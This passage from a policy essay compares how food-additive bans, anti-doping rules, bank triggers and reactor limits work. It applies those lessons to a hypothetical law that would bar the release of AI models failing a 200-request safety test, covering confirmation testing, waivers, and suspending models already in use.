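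The first major test came in 1977, when the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats whose diet was 5% saccharin. Saccharin was by then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, because the FDA had banned its main rival, cyclamate, several years earlier. Diabetics and dieters protested in large numbers. That November Congress imposed an 18-month moratorium on a ban and required a warning label instead, then repeatedly extended the moratorium.

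Later research indicated that the tumours depended on features of rats' urine that people don't share. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress repealed the warning. The moratorium turned out to be right, but Congress didn't know that in 1977. It acted because millions of people wanted saccharin and had no substitute. The cyclamate ban had caused much less trouble, when saccharin was still available.

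The courts enforced the clause as written. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA couldn't approve a dye called Orange No. 17, although the estimated risk of cancer was one in 19 billion. The Environmental Protection Agency had permitted traces of four pesticides in processed food because it considered the risk negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court held that the clause had no exception for negligible risks and that only Congress could create one.

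The pesticide rule could make food less safe, because it could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while an older and more harmful one stayed in use. In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause. They now must meet a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", which restores much of the judgement the original rule removed.

The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025, the FDA withdrew approval for the colouring Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines "as a matter of law", because two studies had found cancer in male rats given high doses (FDA, 2025). The agency also said that the mechanism behind these cancers doesn't occur in humans and that the available science didn't support claims of a risk to people. Food manufacturers have until January 15, 2027 to change their recipes, and drug makers have until January 18, 2028.

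The clause required the FDA to ban the dye but set no deadline. The FDA ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 on the same legal ground but left it in food for another 35 years. It acted on food only after consumer groups petitioned it in 2022. By the time it did, California had passed its own ban, according to Haynes Boone's *Citing No Risk to Humans, FDA Revokes Authorization of Color Additive* (2025), which also mentions widespread criticism of the delay.

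After the decision, companies could still object in writing and ask for a hearing and a stay to postpone the order, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). But a hearing about the risk to people would have been of little help, because the law made that risk irrelevant.

### Athletes who test positive

Most international sport follows the World Anti-Doping Code, which the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) maintains. Officials divide an athlete's urine into two bottles, A and B. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in the A sample, the authority in charge checks whether the athlete had medical permission and whether the testing followed the rules. For the more serious substances, such as anabolic steroids, a provisional suspension is then mandatory. The athlete can have a hearing before the suspension or soon after it starts.

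The athlete can also ask the laboratory to test the B sample. If that test doesn't confirm the first result, the suspension ends. If it does, strict liability applies, meaning athletes have broken the rules if the substance was in their bodies, however it got there. Fault affects only the length of the ban, which is normally four years for a serious substance but can fall to nothing if the athlete proves they weren't at fault. The trainer in *Barry v. Barchi* had a broader defense, because proving that he hadn't been negligent would have cleared him of the violation itself.

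Testing the second sample is a good check on the laboratory, but because both samples come from the same urine, it can't show how the substance got there. It also can't reveal what a test misses. In 2006 the American sprinter Marion Jones had a positive A sample for the blood-boosting drug EPO and a negative B sample, which cleared her to compete. A year later she admitted having taken steroids around the time of the 2000 Olympics, which no drug test had detected.

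How much harm a provisional suspension does depends heavily on how quickly someone reviews it. The tennis player Jannik Sinner tested positive twice for traces of a steroid in March 2024. He immediately appealed against both provisional suspensions, and a tribunal lifted each within days because it accepted that his physiotherapist had probably transferred the substance from a spray used on a cut finger. Sinner kept playing, and later agreed to a three-month ban. Another player, Simona Halep, whose case was more complicated, had already missed almost 17 months when the final appeal reduced her ban to nine, so she lost almost eight months more than her ban required.

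#### The 23 swimmers

Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine at a national competition around New Year 2021. This heart medicine is on the list of more serious banned substances, so under the normal procedure the swimmers should have been suspended. China's anti-doping agency suspended nobody and announced nothing. It accepted the findings of the police, who reported traces of the medicine in the kitchen of the swimmers' hotel. Several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer.

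WADA learned of the decision before the Games. It concluded that it couldn't disprove the explanation and decided not to appeal. The public found out only in April 2024, from *The New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD. Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor whom WADA appointed to review the case, found that it hadn't favoured the swimmers and that its decision was reasonable. The American anti-doping agency argued that the rules had required suspensions and public disclosure even if contamination was the cause.

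Contamination may well have been the cause, because the amounts were tiny and a shared kitchen is a likelier explanation for so many positive tests in one hotel than 23 separate decisions to cheat. But the Code already had a process for innocent athletes, which was to suspend them, hear the evidence quickly and then lift the suspension. The agency in effect secretly exempted them before that process began, months before an Olympics in which its own country wanted medals. Even a mandatory sanction therefore depends on the responsible body to apply it reliably.

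The existing rules also fit cases like Sinner's poorly. They let an athlete avoid a mandatory provisional suspension by showing that the positive test probably came from a contaminated product, such as a supplement with an ingredient missing from its label. It wasn't clear whether contamination from a dirty kitchen counted. The 2027 Code, which takes effect on January 1, replaces "contaminated product" with the broader category of "contaminated source", which also covers food and contact with other people. That should make such cases easier to handle under the rules, but it also gives athletes who cheat more possible excuses.

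### How the four regimes compare

| Regime | When the trigger works | Second test | Response to new science | Waiver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks | Late, after loans have gone bad | None, though examiners check the accounts | Regulators can add capital measures; GAO wants Congress to require other triggers | Written reasons and the FDIC's agreement, renewed every 90 days |
| Reactors | Early, when a backup fails | The operator can inspect and test the equipment again | The NRC can change a licence | Short relief, with each case published |
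| Food additives | Early for a new additive, sometimes decades late for an old one | None required | Congress had to change the law for saccharin and pesticides | None for a confirmed carcinogen |
| Sport | After the athlete has taken the substance, but usually before the next competition | B sample | WADA revises its list every year | Contamination, with a prompt hearing |

The reactor limits are probably the best designed of the four, mainly because they take effect early. The first consequence can then be as mild as a repair deadline, so a mistake does little harm. Triggers that take effect late leave only harsh options, such as closing a bank. The reactor operator also learns of the fault first and has a lawful way to fix it, which weakens the incentive to avoid looking for faults.

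Having no waivers didn't make the Delaney Clause stronger. When strict application became unacceptable, Congress exempted an entire product or industry, much as later legislation relaxed fines for carmakers. A narrow waiver in the original law might have dealt with saccharin and negligible pesticide risks while leaving the rest of the rule intact. But the Chinese case shows how easily waivers can nullify a rule when the agency that grants them has an interest in the outcome and doesn't have to explain its decisions publicly.

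### What carries over to a release ban

The imagined clause has only one threshold, and the bank categories suggest adding a lower step. At 12 answers, for example, the developer might have to submit a plan for better safeguards but could still release the model. A model with a true rate of 5% would reach that step by chance about 30% of the time. That error rate would be too high for a ban, but it is acceptable when the consequence is a few days of paperwork.

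A confirmation test would be easier to run on a model than on an athlete, because the testers can keep the exact version of the model and all 200 of its answers. A second laboratory could regrade those answers to catch grading errors, much as a laboratory tests an athlete's B sample. It could also send the model new requests to check whether it failed because of an unlucky selection the first time. The ban should stand until the second result arrives, as a provisional suspension does in sport, but the law would need to set a deadline of days rather than months.

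If the legislature wants a waiver, the bank rule is a good pattern. A second agency would have to agree, both would have to give written reasons, and the waiver would expire unless they renewed it. The NRC's public list is also worth copying. Neither agency should depend on the developer for money or be responsible for promoting the national AI industry, because that kind of conflict of interest made the swimmers' case hard to trust.

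However, the case for a waiver before release is fairly weak. A reactor operator can argue that shutting down is dangerous, but it is rarely dangerous to withhold an unreleased model. The most likely exception is a model that finds security flaws better than any other. In that case, the agencies could let a few organisations use it for defence while still keeping it from the public.

Two more rules would address failures that occurred in banking and food regulation. First, a pass shouldn't prevent the regulator from acting on other evidence. The bank law expressly preserves regulators' other powers, but at Silicon Valley Bank regulators used them too slowly. Second, the agency should have a deadline for deciding whether new evidence requires a change to the test. If researchers discover a new kind of attack, or show that some of the 200 requests are harmless, it should have to respond within,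 say, 60 days. Under the Delaney Clause, the equivalent decision about Red No. 3 took decades, and by then the FDA no longer thought the ban would protect anyone.

### When the model is already in use

A model hosted on the developer's servers can fail a new test months after its release. The developer could switch it off within minutes, but hospitals, companies and other software may depend on it by then. This strengthens the case for relief from automatic suspension, because a sudden shutdown would then cause harm, as it does with a reactor at full power.

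Suppose switching the model off overnight would cost its users $20 million in disruption, and leaving it on causes $500,000 of expected harm a day. If the developer can repair the model in ten days, letting it run in the meantime costs $5 million and is better than switching it off. If the repair takes 60 days, letting it run costs $30 million and switching it off is better. The break-even point is 40 days, and an extra content filter that halves the daily harm would move it to 80. This is why the NRC insists on compensating measures and a short, justified period.

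But those figures are invented, and nobody can supply real ones for the worst AI risks. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail, whereas evaluators can't yet say how much a given score raises the chance of a biological attack. Relief is therefore much easier to defend when a model gives bad medical advice than when it may help someone make a pathogen. For the second kind of danger, the law could require the developer to block the whole subject at once while the rest of the model keeps running.

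Banking rules offer another way to limit the disruption, because the first automatic restrictions stop a weak bank from expanding but leave existing customers' deposits alone. Regulators could similarly bar a developer from adding customers or tools to a failed model from the first day, and shut the model down fully only if the repair fails. Advance notice of a shutdown would let customers move to another supplier, much as the 90-day rule gives the FDIC time to find a buyer. Notice would also help the ban survive politically. Saccharin stayed on the market because it had no substitute, so a ban on an AI model is more likely to last if customers can switch to a comparable one.

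None of this works once the developer has published the model's weights, because a ban on further distribution leaves the downloaded copies in place. Users can also remove many safeguards with some further training, so a low count on the 200 requests is little evidence of what the model will do once users have retrained it. The test for publishing weights would have to take place before the first download and measure what the model can do with its refusal training removed.
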